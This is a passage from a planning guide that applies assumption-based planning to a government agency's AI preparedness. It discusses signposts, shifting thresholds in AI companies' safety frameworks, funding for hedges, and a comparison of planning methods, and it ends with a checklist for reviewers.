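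Even a careful exercise goes out of date if nobody revisits it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, American emergency planners based a list of the capabilities they needed on scenarios from the mid-2000s, and those scenarios still shaped the list long after the threats had changed. In Britain, pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was central to Covid-19.

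One reason people stop watching signposts is that no decision depends on what they find. When Dewar and colleagues surveyed other planning methods, they were surprised at how rarely signposts and prepared actions appeared together. The team should tie each signpost to a decision that somebody will have to make, and put it on the agenda of an existing meeting. The team should also take the first reading before the exercise ends, because this soon shows whether the data exist. If nobody is willing to watch a signpost, the team should delete it and record that the assumption is unmonitored, so that nobody expects a warning.

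### Thresholds that move

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe what they will do when a model reaches a certain level of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that these commitments have sometimes weakened without clear justification, that companies keep discretion at key decision points, and that most have no independent oversight of safety decisions. Mengesha and colleagues add that Anthropic's policy, as revised in February 2026, makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals.

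A company can have good reasons for such a change, since slowing down alone may mostly help its competitors. Thresholds for signposts sometimes have to change too, for example when a benchmark becomes too easy. If thresholds could never change, people would have to act on measures they know are broken. But once a result is known, anyone who dislikes its implications has a motive to find fault with the measure.

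To keep thresholds from changing unnoticed, the team can date each one and apply any change only to future readings. For the first two readings after a change, it should report the result under both the old and new thresholds. Someone who doesn't have to carry out the response should approve the change. These steps don't settle the argument about whether a signpost should trigger action automatically.

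### Hedges without money

Many exercises end with a list of sensible but unfunded precautions. Dewar and colleagues say that prudent planning requires an organisation to earmark money for hedging and shaping. In their example, an assumption will fail in 2000 and the response takes five years, so the organisation should put the money in the 1995 column of its financial plan straight away. Similarly, if a failure in 2030 calls for a three-year response, a team working in December 2026 should already have the money in its 2027 budget.

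Finance officials may reasonably object to setting money aside for something that may never happen. The team can respond by splitting the hedge into stages. The first stage might pay for a contract that lets the agency rent chips at short notice, with the rental money held back until a signpost appears. If the organisation still refuses to pay, the team should take the hedge off the list so that leaders know they are accepting the risk.

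### Choosing between methods

Assumption-based planning suits an organisation that already has a plan, or a scenario it relies on, and wants to know what could undermine it. The method is deliberately designed to avoid risk, and Dewar and colleagues think this may limit its use in private companies, which have to take risks to make money. For example, a list of things that could go wrong would be little help to an investor looking for the AI paradigm with the highest possible payoff. Other methods suit other questions, and the agency that wants to be ready to test AI models in 2029 could use any of them.

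If the agency had no scenario yet, it could build a set from the main uncertainties. In the simplest version, it picks two, such as how fast compute grows and how fast algorithms improve, and writes a story for each of the four combinations of fast and slow. This quickly gets a group thinking beyond one future. But anything other than those two uncertainties tends to stay fixed in all four stories. If open-weight models lag by six months in every story, the set can't show what happens when they catch up.

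Adding more axes creates a different problem, because there are soon too many combinations to develop them all. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the British government's science office, combines six critical uncertainties into five narratives for testing policies. Even two values for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, so much depends on which ones GO-Science chose. The narratives leave out any policy intervention by the British government, which makes them a neutral background for testing its proposals. The agency could use them to draft a plan and then examine it with assumption-based planning.

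Robust decision making uses computers to test a plan across many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. It developed partly from assumption-based planning, which RAND describes as a foundation for its newer quantitative methods. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends robust decision making when the future is too uncertain for a best estimate. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies it to choosing a mix of munitions.

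The formula from step 2 gives a small example. If compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, the scenario's AI arrives after

t = 9.73 / (ln g + ln a)

years, which is 2.9 years for the central values of 5 and 6. Suppose the agency's capacity will be ready in mid-2029, about 2.5 years from now. It will be too late whenever t is less than 2.5, which happens when g · a is greater than about 49. The agency is still in time if compute grows sixfold instead of fivefold, since 6 · 6 is 36, or if algorithms improve ninefold instead of sixfold, since 5 · 9 is 45. If both happen, the product is 54 and the agency is late.

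A team that tested one assumption at a time would have passed both, even if it knew that failures can be linked. Robust decision making finds such combinations by searching all of them, but it can only vary what is in the model. A new paradigm that made both growth rates irrelevant wouldn't appear in the results, so assumption-based planning is better for that kind of failure.

Scenario scrutiny, which the AI Futures Project proposed in October 2025, is the best way to check whether a policy stays coherent over time. Its main question is "what happens next?" While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the project realised that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist. It went back and added an earlier crash programme to build that technology, which also changed its policy priorities. A list of assumptions might have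 included "both sides can verify the agreement" without showing when work on the verification technology had to start.

The scrutiny also includes checking whether each actor in the story follows its own incentives. One reader objected that this check fails when leaders act on impulse. The AI Futures Project points out that a scenario doesn't show which of its details are load-bearing, and that writers can become too attached to a single story. Assumption-based planning helps with both problems, so it works well alongside scenario writing.

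Capability-based planning is better than assumption-based planning for deciding what a government should be able to do in many different crises. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, coordination within government and between countries was useful under almost every decision rule they tried. They judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities they rated would need to be prepared in advance. Some crises in which people lose control of AI required 12 of the 13 at once, so lacking just one of those could make the response fail.

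These findings are tentative. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. One full set of ratings, covering all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, would take 1,820 assessments. Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't specify when to invest. The agency could use their method to choose capabilities, then use signposts and lead times to decide when to invest in them.

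Probability forecasts are the best choice when a decision depends on one well-defined event in the near future. Unlike the results of the other methods, they can be scored afterwards by anyone. Mandel and Tetlock recommend averaging many people's estimates, and report that making forecasts more extreme has improved accuracy in a large forecasting tournament and in real intelligence work. This correction works only if the forecasters are underconfident. The AI forecasters in step 2 gave revenue ranges that were too narrow, so the same correction would have made those ranges worse.

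Choosing risks by probability can also leave out the most uncertain ones. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those it judges less likely than once in 100,000 years. The agency can work out what to do by considering a world in which an assumption has failed, but not from a forecast alone.

| Method | Best when | Main weakness |
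|---|---|---|
| Assumption-based planning | A plan or scenario exists and someone relies on it | Usually examines one failure at a time |
| Scenarios built on axes | There is no plan yet and the group needs to consider several futures | Whatever is not on an axis tends to stay fixed |
| Robust decision making | A model can link the uncertainties to the result | Cannot find what the model leaves out |
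| Scenario scrutiny | Someone proposes a policy whose steps must happen in order | Can make one story seem too likely |
| Capability-based planning | A government must prepare for many kinds of crisis | Does not show when to invest |
| Probability forecasts | The decision depends on a clear event that is coming soon | Do not suggest a response |

### A checklist for a finished exercise

A reviewer can answer most of these questions from the written results and one conversation with the team.

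1. Does the exercise name the decision or outcome that it tests, and a planning horizon?
2. Would two people with the same evidence agree on whether each assumption had failed?
3. Does the list include load-bearing assumptions that the scenario's authors had neither stated nor doubted?
4. Did the team test load and vulnerability separately, and collect probabilities before writing any stories?
5. Did it look for a single event that could break several assumptions together?
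6. Does every signpost have a current reading, a date for the next one and a named person who will take it?
7. Did the team write down its thresholds before the readings came in, and does it keep a record of changes?
8. Can each hedge be ready in time, and is there money for it in the year when it has to start?
9. Has anyone changed a decision, a date or a budget because of the exercise? If not, can the team explain why the original plan should stand?
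10. Is there a date for the next round, and does it come before the readings go out of date?
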